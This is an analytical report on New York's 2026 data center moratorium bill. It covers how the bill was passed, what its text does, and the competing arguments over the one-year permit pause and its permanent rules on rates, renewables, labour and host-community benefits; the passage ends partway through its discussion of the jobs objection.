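# Arguments for and against New York's one-year data center moratorium bill

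## The bill and how it came to be passed

On June 4, 2026, New York's Legislature approved a bill called the Responsible Data Center Development Act, numbered S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly. The bill would stop the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to large new data centers for one year. This moratorium would not affect existing data centers. The bill would also set lasting rules on what large data centers pay for power and water, where their electricity comes from, how their builders treat workers and what their owners owe to the host towns. No state had a law of this kind when the bill passed. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium in April (King, 2026, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*), but the governor vetoed it.

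### Data centers, megawatts and the three agencies

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers, storage systems, and the switches and routers that connect them. Cloud computing, online payments, video streaming and AI all depend on data centers, according to the New York law firm Cuddy & Feder. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026), defines a data center as a computing facility with a peak demand of one megawatt (MW) or more, excluding facilities that public research institutions control and use for research. The moratorium applies only to "large data centers", which have a peak demand of 20 MW or more.

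A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which equipment draws electricity. Food & Water Watch's *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium* includes remarks by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, equating 11 gigawatts (11,000 MW) with the usage of 11 million households. That is one kilowatt per household, so a data center drawing 20 MW would use as much as 20,000 homes. Other supporters' comparisons give higher household counts. An earlier bill described 9,000 MW as about double the use of all New York households, while one of its sponsors later described 12,000 MW as almost double. With roughly 7.5 million households in the state, 20 MW would equal the use of about 33,000 homes by the first comparison and about 25,000 by the second. All three figures are roughly the number of homes in a small city, but 20 MW is a facility's peak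 draw, and its average will be lower.

AI has pushed new projects far above that line. Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips working on one job for weeks or months. The chips exchange data constantly, so builders put them close together, and the concentrated heat has to be removed, often with water. Answering users' questions with the finished model takes more chips. The industry calls the biggest sites "hyperscale." ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) describes them as housing thousands of servers and needing massive amounts of energy and a steady supply of cooling water. The term has no single legal threshold. Gonzalez used it on the Senate floor for anything over 20 MW, but the projects on file in New York are mostly much larger. Her office's release on the bill's passage, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen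 Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), reported 28 requests to connect large data centers to the grid, totaling 9,682 MW. That averages about 346 MW each, some seventeen times the bill's threshold.

Those 28 projects were in the interconnection queue, the list of projects seeking a grid connection, many of which may never be built. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity market, keeps the queue and studies whether the grid can take a new customer of that size. The Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates utilities and approves their rates, so it has the main say in how the cost of serving a data center falls on other customers. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues state environmental permits, for instance for large water withdrawals or for the diesel generators that many data centers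 keep as backup power. The bill's pause works only through DEC, and towns and their planning boards would still decide zoning and site plans.

### From three years to one

The idea reached Albany in a much harsher form on February 6, 2026, when Senator Liz Krueger, a Manhattan Democrat who chairs the Finance Committee, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles, a Democrat from Ithaca, introduced a moratorium bill (S9144 in the Senate and A10141 in the Assembly). Gonzalez was already a co-sponsor. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group campaigning for the bill, announced it in *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026), and the claim in that title was fair on paper.

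News reports such as French's *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction* (2026) described the bill as a three-year freeze on state and local approvals. The bill itself, *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (New York State Senate, 2026), went further. It would have barred state agencies, public authorities and local governments from issuing a new permit "of any kind" for siting, building or opening a data center of 20 MW or more. The freeze would have lasted until ninety days after DEC had issued new regulations and the PSC had finished its work on rates. DEC could not have issued its regulations until three years after the law took effect and had no deadline for doing so, so the freeze would have lasted at least three years, with no maximum length.

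The proposal gained sponsors over the spring, and local governments began to act on their own. The town of Oneonta, in central New York, adopted a 12-month moratorium in May after a company sought to rezone more than 150 acres of farmland. Advocates rallied at the Capitol on May 13. Hochul, who was running for re-election, did not take a position. In late May she said a moratorium was "not a statewide approach necessarily" but that she was looking at it intensely, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026).

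In June the Legislature took up an omnibus, a single bill assembled from several others. Kelles wrote in a newsletter to constituents, hosted by the New York State Assembly, that prolonged budget negotiations had left about a week for all other policy, and that one bill was quicker to pass than five. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the omnibus, with its one-year pause, a compromise after advocates had sought three years, King reported. Gonzalez said in the June 4 floor debate that the sponsors had gone from three years to one in response to "the pushback that we were hearing", according to *The Stenographic Record* of the New York State Senate (2026).

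The new sponsors were Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, and Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's Energy Committee. Krueger and Kelles stayed on as co-sponsors. Gonzalez's announcement, the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026), names six Senate bills that went into the omnibus:

- the moratorium (by then S9144A, Krueger and Gonzalez);
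- the New York Sustainable Data Centers Bill (S6394A, Gonzalez);
- the Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act (S8540, Gonzalez);
- the Homegrown Energy Act (S10546, Gonzalez);
- a bill on water usage (S10847, Leroy Comrie);
- a bill on grid modernization (S8546, Rachel May).

Kelles listed five Assembly bills: her own A10141, A9086 and A10852; Barrett's A9039, the Assembly version of the Accountability of Costs act; and Yudelka Tapia's A9297, the source of the rules on benefits for host communities. She wrote that the labor standards do not appear to derive directly from any of these bills. Gonzalez told the Senate that the sponsors had written the standards after contact with the building trades.

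The pause, which had been the bill's whole purpose in February, became one part of a larger package. It was shortened to a fixed year and would bind only DEC. The 20 MW threshold did not change.

### Four days in June

Gonzalez and Barrett introduced the omnibus late in the evening on Monday, June 1. New York's constitution requires a bill to be on members' desks in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait. Thursday, June 4, was therefore about the earliest day the omnibus could pass, and the regular session was due to end that day. The Assembly passed its version first on Thursday. The Senate then substituted that version for the identical S10642 and passed it too, so the bill awaiting the governor carries the Assembly's number.

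In the Senate debate, Republicans asked what a single year could achieve. Mario Mattera of Long Island asked why the sponsors had not simply proposed a study, and whether they would propose another moratorium in a year. Gonzalez did not rule out another moratorium, saying she could not know what the state would need before DEC had reported on the industry's effects.

The Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39, Newsday reported. Newsday gave the Senate vote as 44 to 16, but the trade news site TechInformed reported 43 to 17. The second count is better supported because it also appears in the dated record of the bill's progress in *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, a page on the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk. Both houses divided largely along party lines, though PolicyRisk lists one Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., among the bill's Assembly co-sponsors.

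### Supporters and opponents

Most of the Legislature's Democrats supported the bill, as did national and state advocacy groups such as Food & Water Watch and the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), and residents' organizations in the upstate places where developers want to build. Gonzalez's office counted more than 60 memos of support. These groups worry about electricity bills, the grid, and local water and air, and they believe that volunteer planning boards cannot judge such projects without help from the state. Several supporters thought one year was too short. NYPIRG called the bill "the very minimum that New Yorkers deserve". Senator Jeremy Zellner, who spoke near the site of a proposed data center in the Town of Tonawanda the day after the vote, had hoped for a longer pause, according to the Buffalo public broadcaster BTPM (2026).

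The bill's opponents included groups that are often at odds. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, the Business Council of New York State and most Republican legislators opposed it. So did the construction unions, often allies of the Democrats, which made a last-minute attempt to stop it. Local development agencies also objected. Mark Masse, who runs the one in Genesee County, had a project that he said could break ground within weeks if local governments approved it. The opponents fear for jobs, investment and local control, but their objections differ. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Inside Climate News (*New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*) that he was concerned about construction work lost during the freeze and did not oppose the rest of the bill, so removing the freeze might have satisfied him.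 It would have done little for the Business Council, which called the permanent mandates "expansive and unworkable" in its memo.

### What a governor can do with a passed bill

In New York, the governor's time to act on a bill starts when the Legislature delivers it to her, not when both houses pass it. The Legislature usually delivers bills in batches through the rest of the year, at a pace it agrees on with her office. In 2026 it had more than 750 to deliver, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). A six-month wait is therefore ordinary and is little indication of what she intends.

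Once the governor receives the bill, she can sign or veto it. If she does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law without her signature, unless the Legislature has adjourned for good. After a final adjournment, she has thirty days to sign the bill, or it dies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig tells clients in *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* that the bill will not become law unless Hochul signs it. This simplifies the rule but is a sensible guide for a bill decided at the end of the year.

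The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, which is 100 votes in the 150-seat Assembly and 42 in the 63-seat Senate. The June 4 majorities would have been just large enough, on either count of the Senate vote. They are weak evidence that an override would succeed, because overrides are rare in Albany and Democrats who voted for the bill in June may not vote against a Democratic governor in December.

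More often, the governor negotiates changes to a bill before signing it. She cannot change part of an ordinary bill herself, but she can make her signature depend on a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. Her office and the legislative leaders agree on the changes, she signs the original, and the two houses pass the amendment, usually early in the next session. The amendment can change almost anything, including the length of a pause or the size of the facilities it covers. Hochul's signature on the data center bill would therefore not by itself settle the law's final terms.

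On July 14, Hochul, acting without the Legislature, ordered a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached her desk, and its supporters were still urging her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

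## What the text of the bill does and how long the pause would last

The bill, as the New York State Senate printed it on June 1, has eleven pages and twelve sections. The pause takes up ten lines. Most of the other provisions would be permanent, and some would apply to data centers too small for the pause to cover.

### What DEC could not do for a year

The bill would bar DEC from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data center of 20 MW or more for one year after it takes effect. The final section makes the act effective immediately, so the year would begin on the day Hochul signed. DEC could still modify, renew, reissue or recertify existing approvals, and it could give new ones to large data centers that had started construction by that day. Because of these exceptions, Greenberg Traurig tells clients that the pause is "not a blanket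 freeze".

The bill does not define the start of construction. DEC would have to decide whether clearing trees or grading a field counts, and a developer with a site ready would have a reason to start digging early.

The bill exempts public research facilities from both the pause and the permanent rules. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the bill with the governor's July order and says the bill also exempts education and medical care, but the passed text contains neither exemption. A hospital chain with a 6 MW server building would have to follow the rules for a building of that size.

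A new data center usually needs several DEC approvals. Davis Wright Tremaine's legal alert *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the July order may hold up, and the bill would stop the same kinds. Regulators in other states describe a similar set. Pennsylvania's environmental agency, DEP, most often issues data centers permits for earthmoving and stormwater discharge, cooling water discharge, generator fuel storage and air emissions. Indiana's agency, IDEM, requires air permits for backup generators and cooling towers, and the type of permit depends on the site's location, the equipment's capacity and how much pollution it could emit.

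A project that needed nothing from DEC could go ahead, since the pause applies only to that agency. Such projects would probably be rare at 20 MW, because building on open land involves moving a lot of earth and a data center of that size needs substantial backup power, both of which can require DEC approval. The most likely exception is a converted industrial building that already has drainage and a water supply. Even a conversion might still have difficulty avoiding the pause, because the bill stops registrations and certificates as well as permits. The July order stops only discretionary approvals, which DEC can refuse on its own judgment.

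Some old industrial sites may already have permits, which could affect how the pause applies to them. In April 2026 DEC allowed the Cayuga Operating Company to draw up to 1,008,000 gallons of water a day from Cayuga Lake until 2031 for system maintenance, sump pumping and dust control. The company owns the former Milliken Station power plant, where the data center developer TeraWulf wants to build, and belongs to TeraWulf's chief executive, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *TeraWulf Affiliate Approved to Draw 1 Million Gallons Per Day* (2026). John Dennis, a co-founder of a local group that sued to block the data center, told the paper that the company could not legally transfer the permit to TeraWulf, which would need to apply for a new one. If he is right, the pause would block that application, because the bill exempts renewals and modifications but not transfers. The bill does not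 limit how far DEC may modify an existing permit, so a permit holder building its own data center could seek a modification instead.

How long the pause would delay a project would depend on how far along the project was. The bill bars DEC from issuing approvals, but DEC could still accept and review applications, and work on zoning, design and financing could continue. A project two years away from its permits might lose no time. A project that was waiting only for DEC when Hochul signed the bill would lose the whole year, unless it had already broken ground.

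### The permanent rules

The bill's other requirements start at three different sizes, and several of them would apply to data centers already in operation.

| Requirement | Smallest data center covered | Existing data centers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficiency goals | 1 MW | Yes | State sets goals within a year of signing |
| Share of electricity from renewable sources | 5 MW | Yes | From 2030 |
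| On-site renewable generation where feasible | 5 MW | Yes | From signing |
| Prevailing wage, apprenticeships, US iron and steel | 5 MW | Expansions only | From signing |
| Public hearing before a DEC approval | 20 MW | Unclear | From signing |
| Separate rates for electricity, gas and water | 20 MW | Yes | Fully in place by June 1, 2030 |
| Program of benefits for the host community | 20 MW | Expansions adding 20 MW or more | PSC opens a proceeding within 90 days |

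The efficiency goals have the widest reach, since the bill's text applies them to data centers from 1 MW. The state's energy research authority, NYSERDA, would set them with the PSC, NYISO and the state's climate council, and would review them every year. The goals would cover design and operation, including reusing waste heat. Existing operators would have two years to comply. Kelles's newsletter, on the New York State Assembly site, understates the goals' scope by describing them as goals for "large data centers".

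A data center of 5 MW or more would have to get at least a third of its electricity from renewable sources in 2030 through 2034, two-thirds in 2035 through 2039, and 90 percent from 2040. It could generate the power on site or buy it by contract, and an independent verifier would check the figures each year. A separate clause, with no percentage or start date, requires as much on-site renewable generation as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". Because feasibility depends on the site, a data center in a Manhattan office tower could plausibly comply with far less on-site generation than one on a hundred acres of former farmland.

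Data centers of 5 MW or more would also face construction rules. Builders would have to pay the prevailing wage, meaning the pay and benefits that New York sets for each trade and area on public works. They would have to use apprenticeship agreements, or workforce training in industries without apprenticeship programs. Every stage of making the iron and steel, from melting to coating, would have to take place in the United States. Workers who clean, guard or maintain the finished building would be entitled to prevailing wages as well.

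Utilities would have to put data centers of 20 MW or more in a separate service classification with its own rates and terms. Customers in this class would pay the full cost of serving them, including grid upgrades and the utility's return on its investment. Each year, the PSC would adjust rates so that large data centers paid for any rise in commodity prices attributable to them. The effect on household bills would depend heavily on how the PSC calculated that share. The PSC could not approve any utility's rate change unless the proposal included the new class.

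Under the bill, regulators "may" require a large data center to provide insurance, a bond, a letter of credit or similar security, but they do not have to. Kelles says the purpose is to protect other customers if a developer delays or cancels a project. Without it, a utility that had built a substation for a data center that never opened would have to recover the cost from someone else.

Each new large data center would also have to pay for improvements in the city, town or village that hosts it. These could include heat pumps, solar panels and home batteries for residents, and broadband, drinking-water works, noise barriers or its own renewable energy for the community. The developer would have to pay for measures to "fully prevent" added water pollution, water scarcity and strain on sewers, a stricter standard than the usual duty to reduce harm. The bill sets no dollar amount. The PSC would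 decide how much each project owed, taking into account its expected demand for power and water, the size of the community and what residents asked for, with priority for poorer households. The bill sets a deadline for the PSC to open the proceeding but not to finish it.

A critic in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, objects that these rules would permanently raise the cost of even fairly small facilities. The critic worries about "edge" data centers, which process information close to users to respond quickly to requests such as voice commands. The thresholds partly support this objection. A 6 MW facility would be exempt from the pause, the hearing, the special rates and the host-community program, but it would still have to buy renewable power, pay prevailing wages and use American steel. Facilities from 1 MW up to 5 MW would face only the efficiency goals,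 and smaller ones would be exempt from all the rules. The 20 MW threshold is also low for a law aimed at AI giants. Cuddy & Feder's *The State Legislature’s Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development* puts hyperscale AI sites at 100 MW and above, with mid-sized facilities for all kinds of industry in between.

The bill does not require builders of facilities of 5 MW or more to sign agreements with construction unions. City Journal claims that it does, and that this would make almost 80 percent of the state's construction workers ineligible for the jobs. Signing such an agreement would exempt a builder from the prevailing-wage rule, and a builder without one could hire non-union contractors at the prevailing wage. The apprenticeship rule may favor unionized firms in practice, but it does not exclude other firms.

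The bill requires a share of a data center's electricity to come from renewable sources, but it does not require supply and demand to match hour by hour. A data center could therefore buy renewable power by contract and still draw from the grid at any hour. City Journal also overstates these rules when it warns that data centers, which need uninterrupted power, would have to rely on wind, solar and expensive batteries because New York does not count nuclear power as renewable. The real burden would be the price of the contracts, which City Journal does not estimate.

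### Whether the pause would end on time

The same article calls the pause "open-ended" and warns that developers could be in a "holding pattern well into 2028". The hearing must take place at least three months before DEC issues a permit, and DEC must finish the environmental impact report within eighteen months of the bill becoming law. The critic thinks developers are unlikely to get permits before the report is out, and expects it to be late. New York's 2019 climate law required major regulations by January 2024, but the state had still not published them in 2026, when the budget gave it four more years. Once the environmental impact report was out, opponents could use its findings against a project.

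The June bill's ban on permits ends one year after the act takes effect, even if the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) has not finished its study. Once the study is done, DEC's only duty is to recommend laws and regulations, and permits do not have to wait for those either. The February bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, tied the end of its freeze to regulations informed by DEC's study. The June bill has no equivalent, so a late report would not lengthen the pause. Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* that an earlier New York pause was about to run out with its study still missing.

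The hearing doesn't have to add three months either, because a developer could hold it during the pause. The developer must give residents thirty days' notice and describe the project's expected energy and water use and the tax breaks and other incentives it is seeking. DEC and the PSC would set the requirements for the hearing, and the bill gives them no deadline. If they took most of the year to do so, the first permits would slip into 2028. That delay is a real risk, but the agencies could avoid it by issuing a few pages of instructions.

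The hearing rule could cause more trouble for projects that are exempt from the pause. The exemption for data centers already under construction covers only the ban on permits. Read literally, the hearing rule would require a developer who had broken ground before Hochul signed, but still needed one DEC approval, to announce a hearing, hold it and then wait three months, which would take about four months in total. DEC might read the rule more generously because it refers to a place where a data center "is to be constructed", but the text is unclear.

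DEC could not easily hold applications until its report was ready. State permit law gives it fifteen days to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. For minor projects, it then has forty-five days to decide, under the section reproduced in Justia's *Minor Projects* (2022). It can extend these deadlines only if the applicant agrees, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the law. DEC has more time for major projects, which would include most large data centers. The bill does not suspend these deadlines during the pause or specify what DEC should do when a decision is due but it may not issue a permit. DEC could refuse the application or ask the developer to agree to wait.

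There is more room for delay before an application counts as complete. Under the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), public bodies must review a project's environmental effects before approving it, and they can ask the developer for more information. Opponents can also ask for more, and can sue if they think the review fell short. City Journal says a data center planned in 2010 for Somerset, in Niagara County, collapsed after a single opponent made a meritless claim that the town had broken the review law. An official report on the industry's harms would give future opponents better material. Reviews and challenges could well delay some projects until 2028, but they could do so under existing law too. Other projects, with a finished review and a completed hearing, could get their permits on the first day after the pause.

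### A calendar for a December signature

Hochul has often left large or controversial bills until late in the year, Hughes reported, so a decision in mid-December is plausible. If she signed the bill unchanged on December 15, 2026, the main dates would be these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | The act takes effect and the pause begins |
| March 15, 2027 | Last day for the PSC to open its proceeding on host-community benefits |
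| August 16, 2027 | Last day to announce a hearing for a developer who wants a permit as soon as the pause ends |
| September 15, 2027 | Last day to hold that hearing |
| December 15, 2027 | DEC may issue permits again; efficiency goals are due |
| February 16, 2028 | Last day to post a draft impact report and still allow 120 days for comment |
| June 15, 2028 | Final impact report is due |

A later signature would delay all these dates by the same number of days. A chapter amendment could also change them, and in July Hochul was still negotiating with the Legislature over broader legislation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

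The February date for the draft is generous to DEC, because the agency would still have to take comments for 120 days, hold hearings in at least five of the state's nine regions, and then revise the report. Even so, DEC could comply with the law without producing a draft by the time permits resumed in December 2027.

### Permits before the study

For many supporters, the study is the reason for the pause. Kelles's newsletter describes the year as time to understand the effects on the grid, water and communities "before approving additional hyperscale facilities". In Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Liz Moran, the group's New York policy advocate, welcomed the chance to "conduct a thoughtful review" first. The bill does not guarantee that the study will be finished before permits are issued. For six months DEC could issue permits without the final report, and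 the bill would give it no ground to refuse an application because the report was unfinished.

New rules would take longer still. New York's legislative sessions run from January through June, so a report delivered on June 15, 2028 would come at the end of one. Unless DEC finished early, legislators would probably take up its recommendations in 2029, more than a year after permits had resumed. DEC could write some regulations under its existing powers, but the bill does not require it to.

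For the report, DEC would have to count the state's data centers and active proposals, and estimate future growth. It would measure the data centers' electricity use and power sources, their water use, the farmland they take, and the greenhouse gases, air pollution and electronic waste they produce. It would record noise at intervals from the property line out to half a mile. It would examine the effects on public health, and on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles. It would also add up the tax breaks, cheap power and other public subsidies that data centers receive.

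Kelles writes that the report would cover grid reliability and the need for new power plants and transmission lines. The bill's list of topics includes neither, although the list is not exhaustive and DEC would have to consult NYISO. The February bill required a study of reliability and transmission, and a separate PSC report on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates. The June bill calls for new rates without first requiring the PSC report, so it requires no study of household electricity bills, one of supporters' main reasons for wanting a pause.

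DEC could close the gap by working faster, since eighteen months is a maximum (it was a minimum in the February bill). To publish the final report by December 15, 2027, it would need to release a draft by August 17, eight months after the signing. A chapter amendment could also make permits wait for the report, as the July order does with its own study. That would put the study before the permits, as supporters want, but it would also make City Journal's objection correct, because a late report would then prolong the pause. The Legislature could set a final date after which permits would resume even without the report, but if DEC missed that date, it would again be issuing permits without the study.

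## The case for a pause made by Garofalo and Adelson

Pat Garofalo and Maxine Adelson, in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* (2026), defend the pause as time to make rules, while many of the bill's supporters in Albany see it as time for a study. Making rules is harder, because a rule is of little use unless it applies before the next project gets its permits.

Garofalo directs state and local policy at the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group where Adelson was an intern. The group started in 2020 to turn the anti-monopoly movement's ideas into policy, according to its *Our Story*. Garofalo also writes Boondoggle, a newsletter about corporations and public money, which published the article in June.

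The American Economic Liberties Project was campaigning on data centers before the New York bill existed. Its *New Brief Offers Roadmap for States to Fight Back* (2025) announced a guide urging state lawmakers to ban nondisclosure agreements, which keep the terms of a project secret, and to cap or abolish subsidies, require public hearings and make companies disclose their energy and water use. The announcement did not mention a pause on permits, and a legislature could adopt all of these measures without one.

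### The argument in four steps

The June article's case for a pause comes down to four claims:

1. The public, legislators and regulators have to decide whether subsidies should continue, how data centers will pay for the power and water systems they need, and how the public will take part in choosing sites.
2. They cannot decide these things properly while developers keep proposing projects and officials keep approving them through a "mishmash of processes and procedures".
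3. The industry has not given the public adequate protection or answers.
4. A temporary stop would therefore give officials time they need and cannot get otherwise.

The conclusion also depends on Garofalo and Adelson's judgment that a bad approval can burden a community for decades, while a pause delays projects by a year or two. They do not want a ban. They can imagine data centers benefiting a town if the owners pay for the harm they cause, shield residents from higher bills, pay real taxes and protect the town in case the AI boom collapses. In *Data Centers Reveal America's Economic Development Brain Rot*, an April essay in Boondoggle, Garofalo granted that data centers are necessary, even for reading his post.

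The claim about the industry is the easiest to defend. Some companies have pledged to cover the costs they impose on other electricity customers, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), but the pledges are voluntary, so households cannot enforce them.

### Whether officials need a pause to make rules

The second claim is too strong. Garofalo's own April essay reports that several states had already made data center operators pay for the new power supply they require, and no state then had a moratorium in force. South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a law requiring large facilities to cover their own costs, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. In New York, Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects* reports that Hochul told the PSC in February to review how it allocates the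 costs of serving large users. The Legislature also wrote the bill's permanent rules while DEC was still free to issue permits.

*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), the most detailed free-market reply, also cites a report by the consulting firm E3. The report counts at least 38 special tariffs that utilities created for very large customers between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in the last two years. These tariffs can include minimum bills, long contracts, deposits and exit fees. The Data Center Coalition paid for the report, but the tariffs are public, so anyone can check the count.

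However, at least one of the tariffs that Depp offers as an alternative to a pause came out of a pause, which helps the case for one. American Electric Power's Ohio utility developed that tariff to protect its other customers from speculative projects. The utility had stopped connecting new data centers until July 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*. Garofalo also complained in the April essay that many reform bills had stalled or been weakened.

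Officials can make rules without a pause, but projects approved in the meantime may escape them. This more modest version of the claim is easier to accept. How much it matters depends on how easily a decision can be changed later. Regulators can change electricity rates after a data center has opened, and the bill would put existing large data centers in the new rate class. The main exception is equipment that a utility builds for a customer who never arrives. Subsidies are harder to undo because officials grant them for years at a time, and the choice of a site is almost permanent.

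By that reasoning, a pause should help most with decisions about subsidies and sites, but the bill's pause does little for either because it binds only DEC. The bill would not cut any subsidy, and during the year towns could still approve sites and local development agencies could still grant tax breaks.

The bill's rules on rates are much stronger, but they do not fit Garofalo and Adelson's timetable, in which regulators would have to create new power and water rates "during that year". The text printed by the New York State Senate gives utilities until June 2030. If the pause began in December 2026, that deadline would fall about two and a half years after the pause ended.

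Their summary is imprecise in other ways. They call the pause a moratorium on "data center development", although it would stop only DEC approvals for large data centers. They also leave out DEC's impact report. A newsletter can't list every clause, and they are right about the labor rules, the public hearings and the cut from three years to one. But the error about rates matters because it makes the pause seem long enough for the rules it is meant to allow time for.

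The program of benefits for host communities is a better example for their case. If the PSC settled the program's terms within the year, which the bill does not require, the first developers to get permits after the pause would know what they owed.

### Bargaining power, and the cost of late rules

Garofalo and Adelson say the industry rushes construction through secret meetings and nondisclosure agreements. If they are right, delay gives the public some leverage. Depp, who opposes pauses, observes that a company short of computing capacity may lose more by waiting years for a grid connection than by paying for its own expensive generation. Such a company should be willing to make concessions to start sooner.

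A single town can rarely use this leverage, because the developer can build in the next town. The AI Now Institute, which supports pauses, warns that local moratoriums may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections. A statewide pause would keep New York's towns from undercutting one another, but a developer could still build in Pennsylvania. The state's leverage would be greatest over companies that need something specific to New York, such as a site near their customers or a former power plant with a grid connection.

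The fixed end date further weakens the state's bargaining position, because a developer who expects permits to resume after twelve months can wait and offer nothing. The February bill's open-ended freeze would have put far more pressure on developers.

Advance warning can also make a pause less effective. After Arizona's governor signed a law suspending a tax break for data centers, developers submitted 113 applications in the two weeks before the deadline, compared with 123 in the previous thirteen years. Many were for extra buildings at existing sites, according to The Copper Courier's *Data center developers rush for Arizona tax breaks before three-year moratorium*. The New York bill's exemption for projects already under construction gives developers a similar reason to hurry, though the rush would probably be smaller because applying for a tax break is much easier than preparing a construction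 site.

Garofalo and Adelson do not consider what happens if the rules come late. If officials finish the rules during the pause, New York loses up to a year of construction work and tax payments on the delayed projects but gets better terms on them for decades. If officials finish late, the same projects get their permits a year later on much the same terms as they would have without a pause, and New York bears the losses from the delay while gaining only what DEC has learned by then. The bill's wage and hearing rules would apply either way, but they don't need a pause to take effect.

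So the comparison between a year's delay and decades of harm is incomplete, because it leaves out how much the delay is likely to improve the terms. For electricity rates under this bill, that improvement looks small.

### Fear and the patchwork of local rules

Garofalo and Adelson answer four objections to moratoriums in general. One is that residents act on fear. A data center lawyer in Nashville told reporters that the community was "reacting based on fear, not facts", and two Republican members of the North Carolina House argued that worries about water and the grid are out of date. Garofalo and Adelson call this objection an insult and a reason for a pause. If the industry has the facts on its side, they argue, it can use the time to present them. They take the industry's secrecy as a sign that it can't make its case with facts.

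The first half of this reply is good, because a year of open hearings ought to help if the public is misinformed. The inference from secrecy is weaker, because companies have commercial reasons to hide their plans. Garofalo's April essay quotes Ron Watson, a Maryland state senator, who defended nondisclosure agreements because they shield a company from competitors. That may be a poor reason for a public official to sign one, but a company with a sound project could want one too. The article also says that the residents' fears are correct without offering any measurements to show it.

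Another objection is that a patchwork of local moratoriums makes a state unpredictable and drives investors away. The Data Center Coalition has warned legislators in Illinois and Colorado about losing competitiveness. Garofalo and Adelson reply that corporations routinely deal with different state rules on taxes, labor and land, and fight to keep those differences when they benefit from them. They add that data centers do little to attract other businesses, so a state loses little if some go elsewhere.

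But a company can estimate the cost of a higher tax more easily than the cost of rules that nobody has written yet. S&P Global (2026) describes Oregon's market as uncertain until the state replaces its temporary suspension of a tax break with something permanent, even though the suspension does not stop anyone from building. A pause creates the same kind of uncertainty while it lasts. Clear statewide rules after the pause would reduce the patchwork, which is another reason the New York bill's late deadlines are a problem.

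### Whether China would gain

Garofalo and Adelson address competition with China in a parenthesis, writing that the United States already has ten times as many data centers as the next closest countries, Britain and Germany. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the fullest version of the China objection in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*. The paper calls data centers the engines of the AI economy and says the country cannot slow down while it competes with China. It quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, who responded to Hochul's July order with "China wins".

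Counting data centers does not answer this objection. A 1 MW server building and a 1,000 MW campus each count as one data center under the New York bill's definition. A country's ability to train and run AI models depends on the number and quality of its chips and on the electricity to run them, and a country with fewer data centers could have more of both. The Washington Examiner piece gives a more relevant figure, that the United States hosts 54 percent of the world's hyperscale data centers, but that is still a count of buildings. Both figures also describe existing data centers, while the objection is about who will build faster from now on.

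The article does not make a better reply, which is that delaying some of New York's planned data centers by a year would be hard to detect in a comparison of the United States with China. Depp reports that the interconnection queue in Texas holds about 474,000 MW, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. The 28 large data centers in New York's queue equal only about 2 percent of that total, and both queues include many speculative projects.

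The opponents' arguments also conflict with each other. Depp maintains that when one place refuses a data center, the demand goes elsewhere. If it goes to another state, New York loses the investment but the country keeps the computing capacity. Opponents can still argue that moving takes time and that some projects would go abroad, but they can't count the full loss for both New York and the country.

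The China objection is a weak argument against New York's bill, but it gets stronger as more states act. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state had finished an audit, Depp reports. The objection is a serious one against a national pause, which would leave developers nowhere in the country to go. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed such a pause for AI data centers above 20 MW, to last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Brookings.

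### A data center or nothing

Garofalo and Adelson find the objection about lost jobs and tax revenue the most persuasive. Missouri state senator Mike Cierpiot has warned that a moratorium would cost school districts and local governments money, and supporters of data centers in North Carolina point to work for electricians, plumbers and security staff. Garofalo and Adelson reply that this objection assumes a town must choose between a data center and nothing, when other projects could bring more lasting jobs and more business for local firms.

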